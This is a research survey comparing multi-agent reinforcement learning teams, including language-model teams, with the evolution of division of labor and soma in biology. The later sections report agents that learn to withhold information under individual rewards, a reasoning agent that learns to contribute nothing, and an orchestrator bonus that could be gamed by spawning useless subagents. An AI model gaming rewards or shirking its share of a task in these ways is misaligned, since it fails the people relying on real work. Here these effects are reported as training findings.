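Kim and colleagues compared Prism with separate networks, full sharing (with and without labels) and the four older methods on three benchmarks, with five training runs each. In level-based foraging, three agents collect food items, some of which a single agent cannot lift. In SMACv2, five units fight five others in StarCraft. In MaMuJoCo, each agent controls different joints of one simulated body, such as those in a cheetah's front or hind legs.

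Full sharing beat separate networks in foraging and in StarCraft. Kim and colleagues explain that agents in these tasks mostly need to behave similarly, such as by firing at the nearest enemy, so learning quickly from pooled experience matters more than being able to differ. Separate networks beat full sharing in MaMuJoCo, where all agents receive the same observation, so a shared policy without agent labels cannot give them different roles, as in Kuba's game.

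Prism roughly matched or outperformed the best methods on all three benchmarks. Its clearest advantage was that it needed less extra data to tell agents apart. With 1,024 agents, this data made up 15 percent of the total for Prism, 32 percent for SNP and 99.9 percent for Kaleidoscope.

During training on a four-legged body, the agents' masks grew steadily more different. The training objective included a bonus for differing masks, so this alone is poor evidence that the task required specialists. Removing the bonus substantially lowered performance on the same body, which is better evidence.

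The foraging result can be reconciled with Amir and colleagues' calculation that diversity often helps in the same benchmark. Their calculation compares agents that act alike with agents that act differently, whether or not they share weights. If one agent can lift any item, three agents can collect three items by spreading out, but only one if they all go to the same item. Three copies of one network standing in different places can each walk to the nearest item, so they can act differently and still benefit from sharing weights.

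### Measuring how differently agents behave

Comparing weights would therefore not show whether agents have different roles. Hu and colleagues measure the difference between two agents by comparing what they do in the same situations:

*d*ᵢⱼ = ∫ *D*[*F*ᵢ(· | *x*), *F*ⱼ(· | *x*)] *p*(*x*) d*x*

When the distance compares policies, *x* is an observation, *F*ᵢ(· | *x*) gives the probabilities of agent *i*'s actions given *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight *p*(*x*) reflects how often the observation occurs. Suppose robot 1 turns left at a blocked aisle 90 percent of the time, robot 2 does so 10 percent of the time, and they otherwise behave identically. If blocked aisles make up 5 percent of observations and *D* is the difference in the probability of turning left, the distance is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The distance can therefore be small when agents behave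 very differently in rare situations, even if those situations decide the team's result.

In practice, observations are too numerous to list and policies may have different mathematical forms. Hu and colleagues therefore sample situations from training, use a neural network to translate each agent's responses into a common format, and compare the translations. The same formula can measure differences in what agents observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect it, and what rewards they receive. A combined version measures several of these differences at once.

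The HetDPS training method periodically calculates the combined distances during training, groups similar agents to share a network, and chooses which earlier policy each new group inherits. It matched or beat the other methods tested, though it trained at 71 percent of the speed of full parameter sharing.

The measurements from StarCraft battles are more informative for the comparison with biology. Two of the tasks used the same mixed team of two marauders, seven marines and one medical aircraft. The agents moved toward the same policy in the easier task despite controlling different types of unit, while in the harder task the measured differences between their policies closely matched the unit types. Teams of identical units also developed different roles in some battles. An agent's role thus depended on the task as well as on its unit type.

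### Division of labor that evolved

When leafcutter ants harvest trees, often some cut leaves and let the pieces fall while others carry the pieces to the nest. Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, simulated a robot version of this task. Teams of four had to bring objects from the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. Robots climbed the slope at a tenth of their speed on flat ground, but objects dropped on the slope slid down and stopped in a pile.

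The first experiments used three hand-written strategies. Droppers stayed at the top of the slope and pushed objects down, collectors stayed at the bottom and carried them from the pile to the nest, and generalists did the whole job. In tests of every possible mix, two droppers and two collectors did best on the slope, with 144 objects in 5,000 seconds. On flat ground, four generalists did best, with 120.

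In the main experiment, Ferrante and colleagues gave the robots only simple abilities, such as moving toward a light, wandering, and picking up or dropping an object. An evolutionary program combined these into rules. Every robot in a team had the same rules, and selection acted on the number of objects the whole team delivered. In 13 of 22 runs on the slope, the teams evolved to move most objects in two stages, with one robot dropping an object and another collecting it. The best of these teams delivered 135 objects, which was not significantly different from the number delivered by the best hand-written mix. On flat ground, no run produced this division of labor.

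The evolved robots switched roles. They tended to start as droppers and move down as the pile grew, and a robot that found no objects in the pile went back up to the source. All the robots followed the same rules, but they behaved differently because they were in different places at different times. Some evolutionary runs on the slope got stuck with generalists, although specialists would have delivered more objects.

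Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, found a similar effect in digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. The programs earned rewards for carrying out computations and lost time when they switched between them. Groups evolved a division of labor, and when switching took a long time, many individuals lost the ability to do the tasks alone. A model of insect workers, *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* (2012), also produced specialists from identical workers when the colony lost time to switching. But specialists sometimes evolved in the model without a direct benefit from specializing, so their presence does not prove that specialization itself helped the colony.

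None of these experiments produced a soma. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) produced one in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* by making useful work damage the worker's genome. In living cells, the chemistry that supplies energy also produces molecules that can harm DNA. An organism may therefore benefit if some cells do this "dirty work" while others keep an undamaged copy of the genes.

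Goldsby and colleagues' digital world held 400 "multicells", each growing from one cell to as many as 25. Cells earned resources for their multicell by performing any of nine kinds of logical operation, and all but the simplest kind could cause mutations in the cell that performed them. A multicell with enough resources reproduced through a single eligible cell chosen at random. Any cell could execute an instruction that made itself and its descendants permanently ineligible. The researchers counted ineligible cells as soma if they also did a disproportionate share of the damaging work.

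The outcome depended on how damaging the work was. With no damage, few cells became ineligible. With very high damage, cells that did the work damaged their own programs so badly that the first steps toward a soma could not be beneficial. At an intermediate level, where each instruction in a cell's program had a 0.00075 probability of mutating every time the cell performed an operation, an average of 72 percent of cells became ineligible, and they did 99 percent of the damaging work. Ineligible cells performed an average of about 64 damaging operations each, compared with fewer than one for eligible cells.

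In experiments by Goldsby and colleagues, some cells, which they call "pseudo-soma", first took on most of the damaging work while they could still found a new multicell. Their descendants later became sterile, meaning ineligible to found one. When the researchers instead moved each mutation to the eligible cell that had been damaged least so far, giving the work to a few cells no longer protected the others, and only 6 percent of cells became ineligible.

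They also tested whether cheats could undo the arrangement by removing the blocking instruction from some cells. These cells spread at first because, unlike the sterile cells around them, they could found new multicells. But the multicells they founded were more likely to pass on damaged programs, and the cheats eventually died out.

A soma also helped populations evolve more damaging kinds of work. In a harsher world where some operations were much more damaging than others, 27 of 30 populations evolved a soma, and 24 of those 27 evolved the ability to perform the most damaging operation. When cells could not become ineligible, only 3 of 30 populations evolved that ability. The experiment shows how a soma can evolve inside a group that already reproduces as a unit. It does not explain where such groups come from, because the designers made multicells compete and pass through a single-cell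 stage from the start.

### Does a trained team have a soma?

Chase (2014), in *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?*, notes that the division into germ and soma separates a cell's fitness from the organism's, because changes in a somatic cell's genes die with the body. The closest equivalent in training is a team member that affects the team's result but whose experience doesn't change the weights the team will use later.

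Roles in a shared network usually fail this test. A labeled robot may only clear aisles, but the program still uses its experience to update the weights of all four robots. This is as if changes in a liver cell could alter the genes in an egg. Such roles are closer to cell types or castes. The best match in Goldsby's populations is the pseudo-soma, whose members did specialized work but could still pass on their changes.

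| Training arrangement | Whose experience changes the weights | Does any member leave no heritable contribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing, with or without labels | Every agent's | No |
| Groups that share a network | Every agent's, within its group | No |
| Masks on a common network, including Prism | Every agent's | No |
| Separate networks, all in training | Each agent's, in its own network | No |
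| One agent in training, teammates frozen | Only that agent's | Yes, the frozen teammates |
| Copies of one network, with updates from only some copies | Only the chosen copies' | Yes, the other copies |

Prism keeps each agent's thresholds private, but its training program adds up every agent's errors to adjust the shared singular vectors. Separate networks also fail the test, because each one keeps what it learns from its own experience, so the team resembles several germ lines living together.

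Engineers sometimes freeze the weights of some team members, including in teams of language models. Frozen teammates literally meet the condition, but a frozen network may have different weights from the one in training, whereas somatic cells carry essentially the same genes as the germ line. A frozen teammate with different weights is more like a tool or a domesticated partner than a body cell.

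The last arrangement in the table comes closer. An engineer could run four copies of a network, calculate updates only from robot 1's experience, and then load the new weights into all four. Robots 2 to 4 would work for the team and carry the same weights, but their experience wouldn't change those weights. However, the arrangement would last only as long as the engineer kept it, and the other robots would get better at their roles only if robot 1 also practiced those roles or learned something useful for them.

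A body avoids this problem because a gene that improves liver cells can spread when animals with better livers leave more offspring, even though no liver cell founds a new animal. Evolving shared weights on a team's total score works in a similar way. In Ferrante's teams, rules for collecting could improve without the program recording which robot had collected what. But the teams had no division between robots that could contribute to the next generation and robots that could not, because all four ran copies of a stored genome that their own experience could not alter.

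Trained teams also lack the pressure that produced a soma in Goldsby's experiment, where work caused mutations. Running a network does not damage its weights, and an update based on a member's experience is meant to improve the team, whereas most mutations with any effect are harmful. Excluding a member from training therefore usually discards useful information. The closest equivalent to mutagenic work is experience that improves one role at the expense of another. Masks and separate networks limit that harm by preventing some of what each agent learns from affecting the others, while still allowing every agent to learn.

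### Is specialization evidence of a new individual?

Gardner and Grafen treat a group as a superorganism when there is no selection within it, and Twyman and Gardner use the same criterion for colonies with permanent castes. By this criterion, a sterile caste is neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism. In their model, Gardner and Grafen count a group's members before those members separate into classes, so some can later give up reproduction but none has to.

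Ferrante's experiment shows why specialization is a poor test of group adaptation. The robot teams on the slope and on flat ground had the same genetic arrangement and the same selection on team output, so by Gardner and Grafen's standard they were equally good candidates for group adaptation. Only the teams on the slope divided the work, and they did so because of the terrain.

Specialists can also have conflicting interests. Buyers and sellers have different roles, and each would like a better price at the other's expense. Amir and colleagues' condition concerns which division of effort produces the most reward, not whether the agents would still cooperate if rewarded separately.

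Division of labor helps with the problem Okasha and Paternotte raised about clones whose members do nothing together. A team in which one robot drops an object and another delivers it is clearly doing something together, whatever its members' interests are.

The loss of independence in the 2012 experiment by Goldsby and colleagues is stronger evidence of a transition than specialization alone, because West and colleagues require that members can no longer reproduce outside the larger unit. Losing the ability to work alone is not quite the same as losing the ability to reproduce alone, but members of that digital world earned rewards by working. Researchers could test for a similar loss in trained teams by running each member by itself. A specialist with its own network might fail because it never learned its teammates' jobs, while a copy of a shared network might need only a different label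 to do them.

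## Experiments on teams trained centrally and run separately

After centralized training, each agent acts on its own observations, so researchers can give a member new partners or remove a member from the team. The results help show whether each agent has learned to pursue the team's goal or only to fit the partners it trained with.

### One team through training

Suppose four warehouse robots learn with MAPPO, a popular method that uses a central critic. All four can run the same policy network, called the actor. The critic estimates the team's future reward from the histories of all four robots (what each has observed and done so far), and often from the true state of the warehouse.

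After each step, the program compares the result with the critic's earlier estimate:

*A* = *r* + γ*V*(*h*′) − *V*(*h*)

Here *r* is the team's reward for the step, *V*(*h*) and *V*(*h*′) are the critic's estimates before and after it, and γ, which is at most 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose the critic estimated 5, a delivery then earned 1, and the new estimate is 4.6. If γ is 1, *A* is 0.6, so the step went better than expected. The program makes all four robots' actions in that step more likely, including those of a robot stuck in a corner.

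MAPPO also limits how much one update can change a robot's policy. If the limit is 20 percent and the robot had a 0.5 probability of turning left, raising that probability above 0.6 no longer improves the training objective.

MADDPG, an older method, suits continuous actions such as a drone's speed. It calculates how a slight change in a member's action would change the critic's estimate, then adjusts that member's policy to raise the estimate. According to Amato, engineers rarely use MADDPG now but have widely adopted its central critic.

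When training ends, only the actor stays in use, and it no longer changes.

The central critic estimates how well the robots' current separate policies will do. It does not contain a plan for controlling all the robots, or estimate what a central controller with full information could achieve. Engineers seldom train such a controller and split it up afterwards, because its instruction to robot 1 may depend on something that only robot 4 can detect.

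### Does a central critic help?

Each member can instead have its own critic, which sees only that member's history. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that once both kinds of critic have learned accurate values, they change the policies in the same direction on average.

Lyu and colleagues use a breakfast game to show how a central critic can make learning updates more variable. One agent picks cereal or pickles, and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent picks at random, the first agent's own critic values cereal at 1.5 every time. A central critic values it at 3 when the second agent picked milk and at 0 when it picked vodka. The average is the same, but the central critic's changing values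 add variance to the first agent's updates. Lyu and colleagues proved that, when the critics' values are accurate, updates from a central critic vary at least as much as updates from individual critics.

A central critic did not solve the climbing game either. It could learn that the best joint action earns a reward of 11, but the two policies still settled on the one that earns 5, as they did with individual critics, because each policy's update still averaged over the other's likely actions. A single controller that chose both actions always found the best joint action.

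In some tasks, the central critic did worse. In one, two agents face two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger, and can listen for unreliable clues before opening one. Together they earn 20 if both open the treasure door at the same time, and lose 100 if they open different doors. Teams with a central critic stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to more variable updates, which made it hard for the agents to learn to time a joint opening. On most other benchmarks, including StarCraft battles, the two kinds of critic performed about equally.

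In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) found a further problem with critics that are given the true state but not the members' histories. Amato illustrates it with the same two doors. The only states are "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right," and listening doesn't change the state. A critic given only the state therefore assigns no value to listening, although the agents need the clues. A critic given both the state and the histories avoids this bias.

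Central critics still have an advantage. Teammates' behavior keeps changing, so the estimates from a member's own critic go out of date more easily. In practice, though, MAPPO, which uses a central critic, and IPPO, a version with local critics, usually perform similarly. Agents can therefore learn to work together without any network that receives information from the whole team, as long as they share a reward and train together.

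### Four places to look for the goal

If the trained robots seem to be pursuing deliveries, the goal could be in any of four places, or in more than one.

| Possible location | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|
| The reward function | Changing the reward function changes the team's behavior without further training |
| The critic | Deleting the critic changes the team's behavior |
| Each member's policy | A member still works toward the team's result with unfamiliar partners or after losing one |
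| The fit between the policies | Members succeed with their training partners but fail with equally skilled partners from another run |

Once MAPPO training has ended, the reward function helps explain how the robots' behavior arose, but neither it nor the critic directs that behavior. Engineers can rewrite the reward function or delete the critic, and the robots will behave exactly as before. This would not be true of a team that kept learning after deployment or used its critic to choose actions.

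The last two locations are harder to tell apart because a team that never changes gives the same results either way, so researchers have to separate the members from their usual partners.

### Playing with strangers

In cross-play, researchers form teams of agents from different training runs. They compare these teams' scores with scores from self-play, in which agents play with their training partners or copies of themselves. If the runs used the same algorithm, the agents may be equally skilled and differ only in the habits they happened to develop.

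The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards of five colors in the right order, and can help one another only with limited hints. Agents that train together easily develop private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which the hint "blue" means that the partner should play its leftmost card. A partner from another training run would take the hint as information about color.

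*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that agents trained with SAD coordinated with themselves but not with other SAD agents. The paper's method, Other-Play, discourages codes that depend on arbitrary labels. For example, the rules of the card game Hanabi would be the same if blue and red were swapped, so agents should not give "blue" a special meaning.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) goes further by training agents to interpret earlier moves as if their partners had played at random, which leaves no room for a code. It gives these average scores for three-player Hanabi:

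| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot that imitates human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-Belief Learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

The Other-Play agents lost 28 percent of their points when they played with agents from other training runs, which means that much of their skill depended on how well their policies matched their partners'. The Off-Belief agents lost almost nothing, but with their usual partners they scored 3.5 points less than the Other-Play agents did with theirs. Both groups did much worse with the agent that imitated human players. Agents that play well with partners from other runs of the same algorithm therefore may not play well with other kinds of partners.

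Researchers are now testing agents with a wider range of partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides stand-ins for human Hanabi players, based on more than 100,000 recorded games. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) trains a main agent with a population of partners. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether methods that work across training runs still work when programmers implement them differently.

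Language models have similar difficulties. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models on a game they had not trained on together and knew only from a written description. In this game, Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The pair gets 1 point if Alice ends the game instead, or 0.5 if Bob declines to guess.

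If the players have agreed on what the light means, they can earn 10 points every time. Without an agreement, Bob is as likely to misread the signal as to read it correctly, so they earn 0 on average if they signal and guess. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat, which worked when it played with itself, but in one game its partner, GPT-5.2, took "on" to mean dog. In their written reasoning, both models treated an arbitrary code as the usual or natural one. Some smaller models did better by removing the wall, and more reasoning helped some models but not others.

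Using the same model for both players did not solve the problem. GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. When told that its partner was another copy of the same model, it did so only about 5 percent of the time. It almost always turned the light on instead, whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Shared weights help with signaling only if the network's behavior as sender matches its behavior as receiver.

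Hayler and colleagues also gave the models a short set of shared principles, which warned against arbitrary codes. The models then consistently removed the wall. The principles reduced failures in six of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But they made the models too cautious in games where players could have developed a code while playing. The researchers suggest further tests in Overcooked, a cooking game in which agents can adapt to a new partner during play.

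An agent can share the team's goal and still score low with unfamiliar partners, just as two people who want the same thing may fail because they speak different languages. In the game with Gemini, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was guessing "dog" to earn the 10 points for the pair. A high cross-play score is more informative because it shows that each agent learned something that works beyond its original team.

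### Losing a member

A team that loses a member may do worse simply because fewer agents are left to do the work. *United We Stand* (2024) found that every planning method it tested did worse as failures increased, and attributes this to fewer agents being left to collect rewards.

A fair test therefore compares the team that lost a robot with a team trained at the smaller size. Suppose a team of five robots scores 100, and a team trained with four scores 80. If the team of five loses a robot and its score falls to 50, having one fewer robot accounts for 20 of the lost points. The other 30 come from the remaining robots' failure to adapt.

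*Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such a failure in a team of three agents that had learned to chase prey with MADDPG. When one agent broke down, the other two still approached the prey but then wandered aimlessly in a corner. The researchers then trained agents to handle breakdowns, giving each one separate critics for the normal situation and for the loss of each teammate. In one test, an agent broke down at step 10. A teammate that could repair it went back and had repaired it by step 24, while the third agent turned back to stay in communication range. The two agents then continued the chase.

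Teams can also learn to cope with failures without training on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) compared two policies for drones that collect data. One was trained only in teams of five and the other in teams of different sizes, both without failures. When drones failed in teams of five, the first policy's success rate fell sharply, while the second's stayed high. A team of five that has lost a drone is much like a team of four, which the second policy had already learned to handle.

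*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes more elaborate compensation in StarCraft, using a training method that disrupts coordination between groups of agents. In one battle, the researchers disabled the team's medical aircraft, so the other units could no longer heal. The team still won. Damaged units retreated, healthier ones held the front, and the team concentrated its fire, sometimes on the enemy's medical aircraft. These examples are individual battles, so they show that the team could compensate but not how often it did.

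*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) uses a virtual coach to adjust how often agents crash during training, based on the team's progress. This worked better than a fixed crash rate.

### Inseparability in biology

Biologists also use members' dependence on a group as a sign that the group has become an individual. Carmel and Shavit (2019), in *Operationalizing major evolutionary transitions*, compared algae, animals and insect colonies on four indicators:

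- the number of members
- inseparability, which their preprint calls "indivisibility"
- reproductive specialization, such as the division between queens and workers
- other specialization, such as different types of body cell or worker

A group is inseparable if at least some of its members cannot survive and complete their life cycle without it. Carmel and Shavit recorded this as yes or no. The alga *Pandorina* qualifies even though its 8 to 16 cells have no specialized roles, while slime molds do not, because their cells can live alone. In their comparison, inseparability appeared before or together with reproductive specialization. They conclude that inseparability may mark the point where a group becomes a new individual, because a cheat that cannot live alone suffers if the group fails.

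The comparison is better evidence for the order of these changes than for their causes. It uses living species to represent the stages of a transition. Carmel and Shavit included a species only if it differed from the others in its group on at least one indicator, so the table does not show how common each pattern is.

Individuals may also become inseparable from their group without a transition. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, argues that people became almost inseparable from their societies with the first Mesopotamian cities, because no small group had all the skills it needed to survive alone. Carmel proposes that human society is undergoing a transition, but *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* objects that members can depend on a society even if it cannot reproduce as a unit.

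Tests that remove a member from a trained team come closest to measuring inseparability. Cross-play measures only how much an agent depends on particular partners. Every player in three-player Hanabi needs teammates, but an agent trained with Off-Belief Learning does about as well with unfamiliar partners as with its usual ones.

Dependence in trained teams is also easier to undo. Carmel and Shavit think inseparability is irreversible in evolution, but the drones became less dependent on a full team when the engineers varied the team's size in training.

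### Why dependence is not a goal

Dependence on particular partners shows that the members form an integrated whole, at least for that task, but it does not show that the whole has a goal. A lock and its key depend on each other in the same way without having one. The Hanabi agents' private codes show that training matched one policy to another, but not that the team would look for another way to score if its code stopped working.

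Strong dependence can even be evidence against a collective goal. The agents that wandered in a corner after losing a teammate stopped making progress toward the prey because they depended on having all three members. The StarCraft team looked more goal-directed because it found another way to win. But a team that has practiced similar losses may only be repeating a learned response. Testing it with disruptions unlike any it met in training would give better evidence.

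Even successful compensation does not show whether the goal belongs to the team or to each member separately. Researchers could investigate this by combining the two kinds of test, removing one member and then pairing each remaining member with skilled strangers. If the remaining members adapted just as well with strangers, their individual policies would be enough to explain the team's persistence. If they adapted only with one another, the explanation would also have to include how their policies fit together. Even then, the team might not have a goal of its own, because the remaining members might each be pursuing the same result and need a shared code to reach it.

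## Experiments with language-model teams trained on a shared reward

Several agents can run on one language model, so researchers can change the agents' rewards while the weights stay shared. They can therefore directly test the earlier calculation in which two copies of one network, each credited with its own reward, learn to defect against each other. In a 2026 experiment, four copies of a small model learned to pool private information when they had a common reward, and learned to withhold it when each was rewarded only for its own answer. Another study found that a common reward can leave one role with almost nothing to do, and traced this mainly to the training formula.

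### How one model becomes a team

As in Avalon-M1, a program keeps a separate context (the text the model works from) for each agent. Engineers can assign roles by starting each context with different instructions, and the contexts become more different as the agents work and receive messages.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams without any roles. Each of four agents received a private number between 1 and 99, and the team had to return all four numbers in ascending order. An agent could message one teammate or everyone, and it chose when to read its own messages. The team succeeded if any member submitted the correct list, and every member then earned the same reward:

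*R* = 1 − 0.25 × (tokens the team generated ÷ tokens it was allowed)

A team that succeeded with half its allowance earned 0.875, and a team that failed earned 0.

The training program used GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem. Here it compared eight whole teams instead of eight single answers, so an agent that only announced its number got the same credit as the teammate that collected and sorted all four numbers.

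Jha and colleagues rewarded the team's best outcome because adding up the members' scores would give a larger team a higher reward just for being larger, and averaging them would encourage each member to solve the problem separately and then argue for its answer.

### Silence under individual rewards

After 200 training updates, teams with the common reward solved 93 percent of new problems. In a second version, the agents had the same message tools, but each earned a reward only if its own list was correct. These teams solved 13 percent. Teams that learned by imitating successful attempts solved 35 percent.

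With individual rewards, more and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually never sent theirs. An agent's number is useful only to its teammates, and sending it uses tokens, which lowers the reward. Each agent does slightly better by not sending its number, but if no agent sends one, none of them can answer. With the common reward, nearly all agents came to send their number before checking for messages, and by the end of training about 80 percent of teams had settled on one announcement per agent.

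The silent agents were copies of one another, but sharing weights did not make them cooperate. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be luck. But a gap of 80 percentage points, with a matching change in behavior, is hard to explain by luck alone.

In a second task, four agents searched separate copies of a maze for its exit, and the team succeeded as soon as one of them reached it. Teams with individual rewards did about as well as teams with a common reward. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can find the exit alone and that its teammates' reports help it do so.

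This explains why an agent would read reports, but not why it would send them. With individual rewards, only the agent that reached the exit earned anything, so an agent could lose the reward by sending a helpful report. The agents may simply have kept a habit from earlier training. Before reinforcement learning began, Jha and colleagues had trained them on demonstrations in which scripted explorers reported dead ends to one another. In the number task, the agents had no demonstrations to copy.

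The maze task also shows how identical agents can divide work without labels. Every agent saw the doors of a room in the same order, so agents that could not communicate tended to try the first door. They succeeded less often when the exit was behind the second door, and much less often when it was behind the third. Agents that could send messages claimed different branches and reported empty ones, and did about equally well wherever the exit was. Disabling messages lowered the success rate by 19 points.

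Jha and colleagues also compared communicating teams with a strong baseline, in which several agents work without communicating and the group succeeds if any of them finds the exit. They trained these solo agents with the same budget, which Zarov and colleagues had not done for Avalon-M1. Six communicating agents beat six solo agents by about seven points. With four agents, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

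The number task gets harder quickly as teams grow. If each number reaches the agent that needs it 95 percent of the time, an agent receives all the numbers it needs 86 percent of the time in a team of four, but only 46 percent in a team of sixteen. Teams trained with four members and a shared reward still solved some problems when expanded to eight, over twenty times as many as teams trained by imitation. With sixteen members, all versions did badly.

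### A smaller repetition

Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial by Ben Burtenshaw and Kashif Rasul, adapts the number task for developers with small budgets. As in the original, four agents share Qwen3-0.6B, a model from Alibaba with 600 million parameters. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results of a run with 75 updates:

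| | First five updates | Last five updates |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the team succeeded | 6.6% | 82.3% |
| Tokens per attempt | 12,827 | 8,026 |
| Messages per attempt | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Teams in which every member made exactly one announcement | 4.1% | 18.2% |

The trained team also solved 26 of 32 problems that it had not seen in training. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 91 percent. A smaller training run of 50 updates reached 60.9 percent on new problems. The two runs used different amounts of training, so they do not show how much results would vary if the same training were repeated.

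Most of these teams succeeded without the routine of one announcement per agent that Jha and colleagues saw after longer training. They still became much more efficient. Early in training, they solved 37.5 percent of problems with eight attempts at each, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. Late in training, they solved 82.3 percent with one attempt at each, using about 8,000 tokens per problem.

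Because any member's correct answer counted for the whole team, an agent could stop once it had announced its number, having done everything the team needed from it. But the team could not leave any agent out entirely, because the task gave each one a number that the others lacked.

### When one role stops contributing

Mathematics problems do not create this dependence, because one agent can solve them alone. ReMA, a training method for such problems, gives one model two roles. A "meta-thinking" agent plans the solution and monitors progress, while a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps. The agents take turns, and every turn gets the same credit, based on the final answer. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning agent often learned to write nothing or to repeat what the other agent had written.

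| Pair of agents | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, with instructions to avoid trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' corrected method | 78.4 |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 on MATH500 amounts to three of its 500 problems, and ReMA raised the pair's average across seven benchmarks from 50.2 to 52.0. A single agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.1, however, and its lead over the ReMA pair is stronger evidence of a problem than the MATH500 drop. The corrected method averaged 58.4.

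To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one turn, so that the model could not use it when producing the next, and measured how much the probabilities of the next output changed. In the untrained pair, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. The measure does not show whether the influence was helpful, because a misleading turn can also change the next output.

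Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a step meant to stop long exchanges from dominating training. ReMA divides the credit for each turn by the number of turns in the exchange. Suppose the reasoning agent can either copy the plan and finish the exchange in two turns, or work through a step and finish in four. If both exchanges reach the right answer and earn a credit of 1, copying gets 1/2 and working gets 1/4. Training then reinforces copying twice as strongly, although both choices led to the same result. Early in training, exchanges with a lazy agent did have fewer turns.

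When both exchanges fail, Zhang and colleagues' formula penalizes the shorter one more, not less as they claim, because a penalty divided by two is larger than the same penalty divided by four. The bias therefore favors short exchanges among the successes and long ones among the failures, so it explains laziness less well than they suggest.

Their ablation tests also suggest more than one cause. The corrected method stops dividing by the number of turns, gives extra credit to influential steps, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. On a set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3, compared with 47.9 when the researchers kept the division by turns, 45.3 without the extra credit, and 50.6 without restarts.

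Conflict between the roles is an unlikely cause, because both were rewarded for the same final answer. Unlike the shirkers in Holmstrom's theory, the reasoning agent gained nothing by leaving the work to its partner. Sharing weights did not prevent the problem, although it had prevented lazy behavior in Sunehag and colleagues' corridor task. The different role prompts probably let the model learn one behavior for planning and another for carrying out the plan.

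### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, simplified the credit problem by training only one member of the team. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that splits a task into parts for subagents to work on in parallel. The subagents run on frozen checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from partway through training. The training program treats the subagents' output as part of the orchestrator's environment.

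The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it can fall back on doing all the work itself, which the Kimi Team calls "serial collapse". But an orchestrator could earn this reward by creating many subagents with no useful work, so the second part rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The last part depends on how well the team completes the task. The weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the team's performance.

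The Kimi Team also limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 10 and 40 steps, for a total of 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, each subagent takes 20 steps and the total is 21. In searches that covered many sources, the system finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its accuracy score for the items it found also rose from 72.8 to 79.0 percent.

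The temporary bonuses resemble the reed stems in ecological scaffolding, an outside condition that holds a group together until it can do without that support. Parallel work grew during training even as the bonuses shrank, but the limit on critical steps still favored delegation. The frozen subagents also could not learn to stop cooperating, so the experiment does not show whether agents that were all learning would have kept cooperating.

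The subagents pass the test for soma used earlier. They affect the team's result, but their experience does not change the weights they run on. Their work still affects what the orchestrator learns, much as a healthy liver affects which genes an animal passes on.

Even so, the subagents are closer to tools than to body cells, because their weights differ from the orchestrator's. The difference grows with every update, and the subagents were smaller models during the first part of training. This training also cannot improve the subagents themselves. The orchestrator can only learn to choose better subtasks and give clearer instructions.

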